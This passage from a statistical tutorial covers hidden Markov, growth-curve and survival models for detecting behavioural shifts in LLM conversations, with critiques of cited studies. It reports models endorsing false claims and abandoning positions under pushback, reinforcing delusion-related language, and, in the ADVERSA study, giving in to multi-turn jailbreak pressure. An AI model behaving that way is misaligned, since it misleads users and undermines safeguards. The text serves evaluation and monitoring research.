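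| Turn | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Filtered | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Smoothed | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

If a turn has no meaningful score, the analyst allows for a switch and skips the second step.

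The filter reacts quickly when behavior returns to normal. If the replies at turns 21 and 22 were both correct, the probability would fall from 0.93 to 0.49. CUSUM would need seven correct replies in a row to get back to zero.

These probabilities depend heavily on the assumed transitions. A 0.95 chance of staying in the same state at each turn implies at least one switch in 62% of 20-turn conversations. If the chance of staying is 0.995 and the chance of starting in the shifted state is 0.005, only 9% of conversations contain a switch. The filter then gives 0.14 at turn 13, 0.46 at turn 16 and 0.75 at turn 17. An alarm threshold for the filter should therefore be set using unshifted conversations, as for any other detector.

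### Smoothing and decoding

Once the transcript is complete, the analyst can also use the later turns. A backward pass starts with $\beta_T(i) = 1$ at the last turn and computes

$$\beta_t(i) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f_j(S_{t+1})\, \beta_{t+1}(j),$$

which is the probability of all later scores if the state at turn $t$ is $i$. Multiplying the filtered probabilities by these values and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the smoothed probabilities in the table's last row. At turn 14, a correct reply lowers the filtered probability to 0.37, but the smoothed probability is 0.88 because four endorsements follow. The endorsement at turn 4 has the opposite pattern. Its filtered probability of 0.22 falls to 0.04 because four correct replies come next.

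An alarm can't use smoothed probabilities, because they depend on turns that haven't happened yet. They can also make a detector look faster than it is. With a threshold of 0.75, the smoothed series crosses at turn 12 and the filtered series at turn 16, so an analyst who used the smoothed series would report a delay of two turns instead of six. Estimating the rates and transition probabilities from the conversation being tested also lets later turns affect the result, so these estimates should come from other conversations.

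Viterbi decoding uses dynamic programming to find the most probable sequence of states, keeping only the best path into each state at each turn. For the invented transcript, it puts turns 1 to 11 in the normal state and turns 12 to 20 in the shifted state, which matches the split found by the offline scan. That exact sequence has a probability of only 28%, and the decoded path alone does not show this uncertainty.

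### Fitting the model

Analysts usually estimate the parameters by expectation-maximization, known for these models as the Baum–Welch algorithm. It starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the smoothed probability of each state at each turn, and of each pair of states at neighboring turns.
2. Re-estimate the rates and transitions, treating these probabilities as fractional counts.

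In the invented transcript, the smoothed probabilities add up to 9.6 shifted turns containing 6.8 endorsements. The first update therefore raises the shifted rate from 0.70 to 0.71. It also raises the normal rate from 0.20 to 0.21. No update can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may converge on a solution that isn't the best, so analysts run it from several random starting points.

One short conversation contains too little information to estimate the probability of switching between states. A 20-turn conversation has 19 transitions, perhaps only one of which is a switch. A hundred such conversations have 1,900 transitions, including about 95 switches if the probability of staying in the same state is 0.95.

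State numbers are arbitrary, so the normal state may be state 1 in one run and state 2 in another. This problem is called label switching. Averaging the rates by state number would then give 0.45 for both states, a rate that appears in neither run. With two states and binary scores, sorting the states by rate fixes this. For a harder case, *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) matched states from ten runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing, before averaging their transition matrices.

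### States that recur

Change-point models, including Adams and MacKay's, give each segment its own level. If a language model starts endorsing false claims, recovers and later relapses, a change-point method estimates four separate rates. A two-state hidden Markov model estimates two, and each relapse provides more data for estimating the rate in the shifted state.

In *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011) worked out who was speaking at each moment of a recorded meeting. Change-point methods can find the boundaries between speakers, but the same people speak repeatedly, so a second step has to group the segments by speaker, and errors in the first step carry over into it. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues chose a hidden Markov model to avoid this problem.

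States can also be shared across conversations. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) fitted a five-state model to 114,662 tool calls by eight coding agents that were trying to prove programs correct. They sorted the calls into five types, such as reading or editing a file. All the agents had the same score distributions, but each had its own transition matrix. Separate matrices fit significantly better than a single shared one. The shared states make it possible to compare how the agents moved between them. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, read for an average of 5.4 calls at a time, while three other agents read for 10 to 15.

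Sharing doesn't help if the states are stages of a gradual drift. Fitting a model to drifting scores may produce low, middle and high states that every conversation passes through once, in the same order. If decoded states never recur, the analyst has little reason to prefer a hidden Markov model to a trend or change-point model.

### How long a state lasts

If the chance of staying in a state is $p$ at every turn, the length $D$ of a stay follows a geometric distribution:

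$$P(D = d) = p^{\,d-1}(1-p), \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.95$, a stay lasts 20 turns on average, but 23% of stays end within five turns, and the most common length is one turn.

The average can also extrapolate far beyond the data. One of Li and Wang's states mixes editing with reading and test builds. Its average length for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than 400 calls, although the agent could make only 100 calls per task. The agent probably rarely left this state before its runs ended, so the data put only a loose upper limit on how long it would have stayed.

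With noisy scores, fitted models often have the opposite problem and switch too fast. Fox and colleagues found that their basic model created redundant states and jumped rapidly between them. Their remedy was a *sticky* prior, which favors staying. It works like adding imaginary transitions to the data. Suppose an analyst has two states, adds one imaginary transition from a state to each of them, and then adds 18 more from that state to itself. The prior chance of staying is then $19/20 = 0.95$. If the data contain eight stays and two departures, the estimate becomes

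$$\frac{8 + 19}{10 + 20} = 0.90,$$

instead of 0.80, and the average stay doubles from 5 turns to 10. The prior therefore accounts for half of the estimated length. Only with much more data would its influence fade.

A *semi-Markov* model lets the analyst replace the geometric distribution of stay lengths with another, such as one that makes single-turn stays rare. This adds parameters and computation. Fox and colleagues didn't need it, because a geometric distribution fit the lengths of their speakers' turns reasonably well. No comparable evidence exists yet for behavioral regimes in transcripts.

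### Transitions that depend on the user

A user's message can change how likely a switch is. If $u_t$ is 1 when the user pushes back at turn $t$ and 0 otherwise, a logistic model for leaving the normal state is

$$P(Z_t = \text{shifted} \mid Z_{t-1} = \text{normal},\, u_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b u_t)}}.$$

Suppose the chance of a switch is 2% after an ordinary message and 10% after pushback. The chance of at least one switch is then 18% over ten ordinary messages and 65% over ten rounds of pushback.

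The user's message can affect the score distributions instead of the transition probabilities. Question difficulty belongs in the score distributions because a hard question may cause an error on one turn without affecting the next. Pushback belongs in the transition probabilities if the model keeps endorsing false claims after the user stops pushing.

### Whether a hidden state is needed

The two-state chains that Simhi and colleagues fitted to refusals are simpler than hidden Markov models because their states are the observed labels. Both kinds of model produce runs of similar scores, but when neighboring scores are equally correlated, the correlation fades more slowly with distance in a hidden Markov model. With the rates and transitions of the invented example, the hidden Markov model gives long-run correlations of 0.23, 0.20 and 0.18 between scores one, two and three turns apart. An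 observed chain with the same correlation between neighbors gives 0.05 at two turns and 0.01 at three. A correlation that barely fades more likely comes from lasting differences between conversations.

A related check is whether earlier behavior helps predict the next step once the current behavior is known. *Taxi* (2026) ran this check on agents reviewing flagged code, sorting their steps into 29 behaviors. Knowing the current behavior reduced uncertainty about the next from 4.2 to 3.3 bits, and also knowing the previous one reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. A hidden state that persisted for many steps would usually make the previous behavior more informative than that, so a first-order Markov chain of observed behaviors seems to be enough for these agents.

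### Choosing the number of states

With binary scores, a model with $K$ states has $K^2 + K - 1$ parameters, which is 1, 5, 11 and 19 for one to four states. Adding a state can't worsen the best fit to the data used for fitting, so analysts need another criterion for choosing the number of states. Fox and colleagues noted that practitioners generally choose this number in ad hoc ways.

One way to choose the number of states is to add them until predictions on new data stop improving much. *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes* (2026) tried two to seven states on records of users' daily activity and picked five, because the gain in held-out log-likelihood shrank after that. Li and Wang also used five, the largest number for which random restarts gave stable results. Stability is useful for interpretation, but a stable model may predict no better than a simpler one.

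The comparison should always include a one-state model, since that is the model with no regime change. When there are many conversations, the analyst should hold out whole conversations rather than single turns, because neighboring turns share a history.

### A study of reliability in long sessions

*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir et al., 2026) fitted hidden Markov models to the successes and failures of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each LLM worked through two long conversations. One went from yes/no questions (BoolQ) to reading-comprehension questions (RACE-H), and the other went from DS-1000 programming tasks to MBPP tasks. The full history stayed in the conversation, so earlier tasks could affect later ones.

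The researchers gave each dataset its own success rate in each state. They estimated all the parameters with a Bayesian sampler, which also gave 95% intervals for the probability of succeeding at the next task. To choose the number of states, they fitted the model to the first 70% of each conversation and predicted the rest. The table gives each session's log score with one state, where higher is better, and the change from that score with more states:

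| Session | One state | Change with two | Change with three | Change with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.43 | +0.20 | +0.21 | +0.22 |
| Claude, coding | −21.54 | −1.58 | −1.51 | −1.41 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.20 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.63 | +0.23 | +0.27 | +0.29 |

The paper used three hidden states for Claude's reasoning session and GPT-5.2's coding session, and one state for the other two sessions. In Claude's reasoning session, the three states had success rates of 0.950, 0.162 and 0.660. The probabilities of staying in the same state from one task to the next were 0.978, 0.939 and 0.952, so stays would last about 45, 16 and 21 tasks on average. The interval for Claude's reasoning reliability was much wider than under a model that treats tasks as independent. The paper concludes that ignoring dependence between tasks may make reliability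 estimates overconfident.

The evidence that these states exist is weak. In Claude's reasoning session, a three-state model improved the log score by 0.21 over a one-state model, which makes the held-out results only about 1.2 times as probable. The gain in GPT-5.2's coding session was 0.27, and in Claude's coding session the one-state model did better by 1.5. The held-out part of the reasoning sessions also probably contained only RACE-H questions, since those came last.

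The fitted states don't match the overall results well either. The published transition matrix implies that, in the long run, Claude would spend about 50%, 23% and 28% of the time in the three states, for a success rate of 69%. The study's reliability estimate for the same session was 89%, and it stayed at 89% when the researchers shuffled the tasks. Label switching in the sampler could cause such a mismatch, as could a prior that strongly influences transitions out of rarely visited states.

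Shuffling also directly tests whether the wide interval comes from persistent states, because it destroys any persistence. The researchers reordered Claude's recorded results and refitted the three-state model. The interval was 0.218 wide in the original order, 0.228 after a full shuffle, and 0.205 after shuffling whole blocks of tasks. If persistent states had caused most of the width, the full shuffle should have narrowed the interval considerably.

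Simulated data point the same way:

| Simulated data | Model | Interval width | Held-out log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent states | Hidden Markov | 0.162 | −716.73 |
| Persistent states | Independent tasks | 0.024 | −737.65 |
| Independent tasks | Hidden Markov | 0.146 | −718.23 |
| Independent tasks | Independent tasks | 0.026 | −717.93 |

The hidden Markov model gave a wide interval even when the simulated tasks were independent. Wide intervals mostly reflect the uncertainty from fitting extra states, so they don't show that regimes exist.

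The log score distinguishes the two simulations. With persistent states, the hidden Markov model gained 21 points. The simulated log scores are about ten times as large as those for Claude's reasoning session, so equally strong dependence in that session should have produced a gain of very roughly 2 points, but the actual gain was a tenth of that.

Even if a model with several hidden states had fit convincingly better than a one-state model, that wouldn't have shown that behavior jumps between discrete levels. The paper lists change-point models and regressions on previous outcomes as alternatives but fits neither, and it includes no gradual trend, so it assumes discrete states. Runs of related or unusually hard questions could also produce clusters of failures. Giving the models the same tasks in fresh conversations would test this, because clusters caused by the questions would remain.

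### Emotional states in medical consultations

Ragu and Jonelagadda (2026), in *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking*, studied people instead of language models. They used 57 mock primary-care consultations and scored each of the patient's utterances for valence (how positive it was) and arousal (how energetic), from both the text and the audio. They then compared an ordinary hidden Markov model with a sticky one that could use up to eight states. These are the results for the text scores:

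| Measure | Ordinary | Sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a regime, in utterances | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Share of regimes with only one utterance | 56% | 6% |
| Switches per consultation | 21.1 | 5.3 |
| Average log-likelihood | 45.6 | 44.2 |
| Agreement with reference labels (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Boundary accuracy, within one utterance (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Longer regimes aren't evidence for the sticky model, because its prior favors them. Its agreement with the reference labels is less independent than it looks, because the labels came from GPT-5.4 rather than human raters. The prompt defined a regime as a sustained emotional state and told GPT-5.4 to ignore minor variations. The labeled regimes lasted 14 utterances on average, which gave an advantage to a model that switches rarely. The two models performed much more similarly at locating the boundaries, which is the harder part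 of the task.

The number of switches also depended on the input. The sticky model detected 5.3 per consultation from text, 4.0 from audio and 8.1 from both together. Ragu and Jonelagadda attribute the extra switches to disagreements between text and voice.

The study assumed discrete states. Both models it compared had them, and the prompt for the reference labels specified them too. If a patient's distress had eased gradually, the study would still have represented it as a sequence of separate regimes.

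### Attractor states between models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns. Some debates paired a model with a copy of itself. They embedded every reply, subtracted the average embedding for its topic and looked at where each debate ended. Different models ended in different regions on average, and three repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. When two different models debated, their final replies were 24% closer together on average than when each had debated a copy of itself.

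The paper calls these regions "attractor-like basins". Its main measure of separation divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest rival by the spread of the model's own endpoints. All eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and the paper takes any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But this ratio can't fall below 1, because the numerator already includes the model's own spread:

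$$\frac{W_A + W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A} \ge 1,$$

where $W$ is the spread of a model's endpoints and $\mu$ their center. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Other evidence does show some separation. Grouping endpoints by model gave a silhouette score (a measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1) of 0.07, which is low but higher than chance would produce.

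An attractor should also make conversations more alike. From the first turn to the last, the spread across topics fell for three models but grew for the other five.

Ko and Geiping's average trajectories separate progressively, and average agreement between the debaters rose from 0.28 in the earliest turns to 0.69 in the latest. Abrupt switches could also produce these gradual curves, because the average rises smoothly if each debate switches at a different turn. Ko and Geiping didn't fit a hidden-state model or test discrete states against gradual change.

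### Testing states against gradual change

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, came closer to such a test, though for the sentences of a model's written reasoning instead of turns in a conversation. They compressed the model's activations at the end of each sentence into a short vector $z_t$ and let the hidden state determine how this vector changes:

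$$z_{t+1} = A_{s} z_t + b_{s} + \text{noise}, \qquad s = \text{the state at sentence } t.$$

With one state, the model is an ordinary linear autoregression, which can describe a smooth approach to a stable level. Models with several states predicted the next vector better, and most of the gain came from the first few states. When the researchers shuffled the reasoning sentences, the multi-state model predicted worse than the linear one, so its advantage depended on sentence order.

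Outperforming a single linear model is better evidence for states than outperforming a model of independent draws, but it doesn't rule out gradual change, because several linear pieces can also approximate one smooth curve.

A more direct test for conversations is to sample 20 new replies at each turn around a suspected change. If behavior jumps between two states, the estimated endorsement rates within each conversation should cluster around two levels, such as 0.2 and 0.7. If it drifts, some estimates should fall in between, near 0.45. An estimate from 20 replies has a standard error of about 0.11, so one intermediate estimate isn't decisive, but several in a row would be unlikely with only two states.

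## Comparing trajectories across many conversations

A scan of the invented transcript gave only weak evidence of a shift, partly because it had to estimate both rates and the time of the change from one short conversation. With many conversations, an analyst can estimate how behavior usually develops and compare each conversation with that pattern.

### Growth curves

A growth curve is a regression of behavior on turn number in which every conversation has its own starting level and slope:

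$$S_{it} = (\beta_0 + u_i) + (\beta_1 + v_i)(t-1) + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $S_{it}$ is the score of conversation $i$ at turn $t$. The average conversation starts at $\beta_0$ and changes by $\beta_1$ per turn. Conversation $i$ differs from that average by $u_i$ in starting score and $v_i$ in slope, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining turn-to-turn variation. The model treats the $u_i$ and $v_i$ as draws from a normal distribution and estimates their variances and covariance.

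*Tailored to you* (2026) fits this model to people instead of language models, with sessions in place of turns. For participants' ratings of closeness, the variance was 4.77 for the starting level and 0.12 for the slope, with a covariance of −0.14. These values give a correlation of about −0.19, so people who started higher tended to rise slightly less.

Letting slopes differ matters because opposite trends can cancel out in the average. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) tests whether users and models adapt to each other's wording more as a conversation goes on. The slope was significant in 10 of 32 regressions on turn position, compared with the one or two expected by chance, and the significant slopes were a mix of positive and negative.

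For binary scores, the same regression applies to the log-odds of a 1:

$$\ln\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = (\beta_0 + u_i) + (\beta_1 + v_i)(t-1).$$

Each turn now multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_1+v_i}$. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026), Qwen3 235B defended a position for ten rounds while a second copy argued against it. A judge decided after each round whether the defender had switched sides. The turn coefficient was 0.50, which multiplies the odds by 1.65 per round and by 90 from round 1 to round 10. For a topic with a 1% chance of a switch in round 1, this implies a 48% chance in round 10.

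Kelley and Riedl gave each topic its own intercept but report no separate slopes. A defender that has switched may also stay switched, and a topic intercept doesn't fully capture that dependence. The published standard error of 0.03 may therefore be too small.

### Partial pooling and short conversations

Fitting a separate line to every conversation gives wild slopes for the short ones, while fitting one line to all of them hides the differences. A growth curve does something in between, called partial pooling. If $b_i$ is the slope fitted to conversation $i$ alone, its predicted slope is

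$$\beta_1 + w_i(b_i - \beta_1), \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/Q_i}, \qquad Q_i = \frac{n_i(n_i^2-1)}{12},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true slopes, $\sigma$ that of turn-to-turn variation, and $n_i$ the number of turns. (This version assumes that nothing is known in advance about the conversation's level. A full fit also uses the distribution of levels.)

Take the informality scores from earlier, which normally rise by 0.05 per turn with a turn-to-turn standard deviation of 0.5, and let true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.05. For a conversation whose own fitted slope is 0.25, the model predicts:

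| Turns | Weight on its own slope | Predicted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.22 |

A steep slope over five turns is mostly noise, so the model gives it very little weight. In real logs, many conversations are that short. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. The mean length is 82 messages, but the median is 14, or about seven turns. Only 19 people wrote the user messages, so a model of these logs should also give each person their own level and slope.

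With pooling, a fixed threshold flags long conversations more often than short ones. If an analyst flags every conversation with a predicted slope above 0.15, about 1.6% of ordinary 20-turn conversations will be flagged. A five-turn conversation will practically never be flagged, because it would need a deviation of more than six standard deviations. To flag the same share at every length, the analyst can divide each predicted deviation by the standard deviation of such predictions at that length, though most short conversations with a real shift will still go undetected.

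The other option is to flag large residuals, but the result depends on which curve is used to calculate them. If a score jumps midway through a 20-turn conversation, a straight line fitted to that conversation accounts for 75% of the variation the jump causes, leaving only 25% in the residuals. Residuals from the average curve, the baseline described earlier, keep the whole jump.

### Curves that bend or jump

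A straight line fitted to scores on a bounded scale can also predict values outside that scale. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) simulated 34-turn conversations between language models and imitations of Reddit users, and scored delusion-related language from 0 to 1. For GPT-5 with imitations of users who had often posted about delusion-related experiences, the mean score was 0.75 and the slope was 0.021 per turn. A straight line with those values ends at 1.10, above the scale's maximum, so the real average can't have followed a straight line. With imitations of users from unrelated forums, the slope was −0.013.

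A logistic curve keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the turn number suits behavior that changes early and then levels off, as several coding agents' manner did in the sessions Ding and colleagues studied. A piecewise line adds a term $c_i\max(0, t-\kappa_i)$, which changes the slope after turn $\kappa_i$.

For abrupt changes, each conversation can have its own change point. If the score distribution is $f_0$ before the change and $f_1$ after it, then

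$$P(\kappa_i = k \mid S_i) \propto \pi_k \prod_{t \le k} f_0(S_{it}) \prod_{t > k} f_1(S_{it}),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of conversations that change after turn $k$. One further value of $\kappa_i$ stands for "never".

Suppose we know from other conversations that the endorsement rate is 0.2 before a shift and 0.7 after it. Suppose also that one conversation in ten shifts, and that the shift is equally likely to come after any of the first 19 turns. The scores in the invented transcript are then 144 times as probable with a shift as without one, and the probability of a shift is 94%, compared with 26% when the prior was the same but the rates were unknown. If there was a shift, knowing the rates also raises the probability that it came after one of turns 8 to 14 from 70% to 86%.

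Much of this gain comes from treating 0.2 as the rate in every unshifted conversation. Nine endorsements in 20 turns are very unlikely at that rate, whatever their order. But some conversations may have a higher rate throughout.

*Latent trajectory classes* can represent this. The analyst assumes that conversations fall into a few unlabeled groups, each with its own typical trajectory, and uses a conversation's scores to compute the probability that it belongs to each group. Suppose 80% of conversations stay at 0.2, 10% stay at 0.45 and 10% jump from 0.2 to 0.7. The invented transcript then has an 82% probability of belonging to the group that jumps and a 14% probability of belonging to the one that stays at 0.45.

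Classes estimated from data need not be real groups. If slopes vary smoothly but have a long tail, a mixture of two or three normal distributions will often fit better than a single one. The software will then report classes such as "stable" and "declining" even though there is no gap between them.

### A smooth average from sudden jumps

Imagine that every conversation jumps from an endorsement rate of 0.2 to 0.7, and that the first shifted turn is equally likely to be any of turns 1 to 20. By turn $t$, a share $t/20$ of conversations have jumped, so the average rate is

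$$0.2 + 0.5\cdot\frac{t}{20} = 0.2 + 0.025\,t.$$

This is a straight line that reaches 0.45 at turn 10. No conversation ever has a rate of 0.45, and none changes gradually.

A growth curve would fit this average perfectly, with a highly significant slope. The rising curves in Kelley and Riedl and in Shimgekar and colleagues could therefore come from gradual change in each conversation or from jumps at different times. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) closely predicts Gemini's average share of agreement at each turn with a first-order Markov chain, which models each conversation as switching between agreement and disagreement.

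The average can't distinguish jumps from a shared gradual climb, but correlations between turns in the same conversation help. In the example with jumps, scores at turns 10 and 11 have a correlation of 0.23 across conversations, because most conversations are in the same regime at both turns. At turns 5 and 15, the correlation is only 0.07. If every conversation climbed the same line and turns were otherwise independent, both correlations would be zero. Lasting differences between conversations would again produce a correlation that barely fades as the turns get further apart.

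Aligning all the conversations at their estimated change points and averaging them again will produce a sharp step even in pure noise, because the scan selects points with large gaps. Averaging newly sampled replies instead avoids this problem.

### When the behavior ends the conversation

Averages also mislead when the behavior under study determines which conversations continue. Suppose half of all conversations have a 10% chance of a false endorsement at every turn, the other half have a 40% chance, and each conversation ends at its first false endorsement. The average rate among the conversations still running is 25% at turn 1, 13% at turn 6 and 11% at turn 10. This average falls because the conversations with the 40% chance tend to end sooner, even though the chance within each conversation stays the same.

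In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) let agents choose at each of 20 steps between taking a small reward, which ended the run, and waiting for a larger one. Some agents could see what their peers had done. The share of peers who have taken the small reward can't fall during a run, but its average among the agents still waiting sometimes fell. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that agents who had seen many peers take the reward were more likely to take it themselves, which removed them from the average.

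*One Battle After Another* (2025) benchmarks instruction following with a simulated user who ends the dialogue when the model's failures exhaust their patience. Half the dialogues had ended by about turn 15 for the best models and by about turn 10 for the others. An average score at turn 20 would therefore include only the more successful dialogues.

A growth curve fitted to all the turns can correct for this if the model is right and the chance of a conversation ending depends only on scores already recorded. If users leave because of something the scores don't measure, the analyst instead needs a joint model of the scores and the decision to leave, and its results will depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

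*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested whether repeated pressure gradually wears down a model's refusals. An attacker model pursued five harmful objectives against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 for up to ten rounds, with one conversation for each of the 15 combinations. Three judges scored compliance from 1 for a firm refusal to 5 for full compliance, and a conversation ended when their median score reached 4. Four conversations ended this way, three in round 1 and one in round 2.

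The later averages therefore cover only the 11 conversations in which the model had held out. If the three early failures scored 5 and the other 12 conversations averaged 1.5, the mean would fall from 2.2 in round 1 to about 1.5 afterwards without any model becoming firmer. But the set of conversations stayed the same from round 3 on, and scores still didn't rise steadily, settling at 1 to 2 by rounds 6 to 10.

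This is weak evidence against steady erosion under this kind of pressure. Even if 24% of such conversations would break down between rounds 3 and 10, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no breakdowns in 11 conversations. The attacker had also learned from single-turn examples. It tended to abandon its objective in earlier, longer trials, and it refused to produce an attack three times in this experiment, so the pressure may have weakened along with the scores.

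### Time to the first shift

*Time-to-event* models, also called survival models, ask when something first happens. Let $T_i$ be the first turn at which conversation $i$ shows the behavior. If the conversation ends before that, the analyst knows only that $T_i$ is later than its last turn, and calls the conversation *censored*. The discrete-time hazard is the chance of an event at turn $t$ among conversations that haven't had one yet:

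$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t), \qquad S(t) = P(T > t) = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\left(1-h(s)\right).$$

The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates $S(t)$ by replacing each hazard with the observed share of events. Take ten conversations. Two have an event at turn 1 and one at turn 2, after which two users leave. One of the remaining five has an event at turn 3. The estimate is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{10}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{8}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5}\right) = 0.56.$$

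Counting the two users who left as successes would give 0.60, and dropping them would give 0.50. The estimate assumes that conversations that ended early would have had the same later hazard as those that continued. This is false if users leave when they notice something going wrong.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies this curve to dialogues of up to ten turns, where the event is the first safety score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. If every dialogue can run for all ten turns, the curve at each turn is the share of dialogues that have not yet scored below the threshold. The paper repeats the analysis with other thresholds, a sensible check whenever a cutoff defines the event.

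To study what affects the hazard, the analyst makes a table with one row for each turn at which a conversation was still at risk, marking the row 1 if the event happened then and 0 otherwise. As *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (2025) explains, the likelihood is the same as that of an ordinary binary regression on these rows. A logistic regression with a separate intercept for each turn is therefore enough:

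$$\ln\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta^\top x_{it}.$$

The Cox model does the same for continuous time,

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta^\top x_{it}},$$

and leaves the baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ unspecified. Its coefficients give hazard ratios. For short conversations, where many events fall on the same turn, the regression on rows is more natural. *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026) notes that replacing the logistic link with a complementary log-log link, $\ln(-\ln(1-h))$, makes its coefficients log hazard ratios too.

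The Cox model assumes *proportional hazards*. If one model has twice another's hazard at turn 1, it must also have twice the hazard at turn 8. Hidden differences between conversations can break this assumption. In the earlier mixture, half the conversations have a hazard of 10% and half have 40%. The hazard ratio between this mixture and a group in which every conversation has a hazard of 10% is 2.5 at turn 1, 1.35 at turn 6 and 1.08 at turn 10, even though the hazard within each conversation stays constant.

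### Challenges to a correct answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied these models to 36,951 turns from nine language models. Each conversation began with a correct answer, which the user then challenged up to eight times. The event was the first wrong answer. The main predictors measured the distance between successive user messages in an embedding space.

Besides Cox models, Li and colleagues fitted *accelerated failure time* models, in which a predictor lengthens or shortens the time to failure. For GPT-4o, a large jump between consecutive user messages had a hazard ratio of about 4.7 in the Cox model and multiplied the time to failure by about 0.15 in the accelerated failure time model. The effect of such jumps changed significantly over turns (p = 0.032), so the hazard ratio is only an average. The challenges also came in eight fixed types, and the size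 of a jump depends partly on which type followed which, so it may be a proxy for how forceful the latest challenge was.

The paper also reports that cumulative drift, the sum of all the jumps so far, protects against failure, and suggests that this is because models adapt. Selection is at least as plausible an explanation, because only conversations that survive can build up a large sum. The accelerated models used summaries of whole conversations, and if those summaries stop at the failure, longer survival automatically produces more cumulative drift. Elsewhere, the paper describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median of 4.2 turns to failure, which suggests the opposite of a protective effect.

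Li and colleagues prefer the accelerated models because their survival forecasts had an average squared error (Brier score) of about 0.18, against 0.34 for the Cox models. But a forecast of 50% for every conversation would score 0.25, and the Cox models did worse than that from turn 3 on. The Cox models ranked conversations almost as well as the accelerated models, so something probably went wrong in converting the rankings into probabilities. At turn 8, one accelerated model had an error of 0.000, which is implausibly low. The forecast could have used information from later turns, or the handling of censored conversations could have distorted the score.

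The same caution applies to their warning system, which estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns as $1 - S(t+2)/S(t)$. On 140 test conversations, it raised an alert before 76% of failures and in 19% of conversations that never failed. The corresponding rates for a simple threshold on drift were 62% and 32%. Li and colleagues ran this test retrospectively, but a live monitor could use only predictors known at each turn.

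### Agents waiting for a reward

Bogdanov and colleagues studied agents from eight model families, varying their personas, whether they could see their peers, and whether they had to question themselves before acting. This gave 64 conditions and 84,540 runs. About one run in six ended early, with a hazard of 6.2% at the first step and an average of roughly 0.7% at later steps.

A discrete-time hazard regression with an intercept for each step gave these odds ratios:

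| Comparison | Odds ratio for taking the reward |
|---|---|
| Child persona, compared with adult | 8.65 |
| Senior persona, compared with adult | 5.60 |
| Neutral about the reward, compared with craving it | 0.26 |
| Required to question itself, compared with optional | 1.10 |
| Alone, compared with seeing peers | 0.99 |

These ratios describe responses to role-play instructions, and the regression assumes that each ratio is the same at every step, but the paper's hazard curves suggest that the ratios vary. Some models had a nearly flat hazard, others failed mostly in the first few steps, and a third group had a second rise near the end. The child and craving personas made the early peak higher. Adding interactions between persona and step to the regression would show how much the ratios change.

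Taking the reward at the first step is behavior present from the start, not a regime change. The drop in hazard after that step doesn't show that individual agents became more patient, because the least patient agents had already taken the reward.

### A lapse or a lasting change

Time-to-event models usually treat the event as a one-time transition, and *Simultaneous Estimation and Model Choice for Big Discrete Time-to-Event Data* (2025) defines it this way. This works for an agent whose choice ends the run, but it fits a chat poorly because a model can endorse one false claim and then correct the next.

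At a steady endorsement rate of 0.2, 99% of 20-turn conversations contain at least one endorsement, and half have their first by turn 4. In the invented transcript, the first endorsement is at turn 4, but the behavior changes after turn 10. An analyst who used the first endorsement as the event would date the shift seven turns too early, and would also report a shift in nearly every conversation that had none. False positives from the judge would add more of these false shifts.

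The analyst can instead define the event as a more lasting change, such as one that triggers a CUSUM alarm. With a threshold of 4, only 7% of unshifted 20-turn conversations would have an event. This definition works only if the conversation continues after the first lapse.

### Studies that compare settings instead of turns

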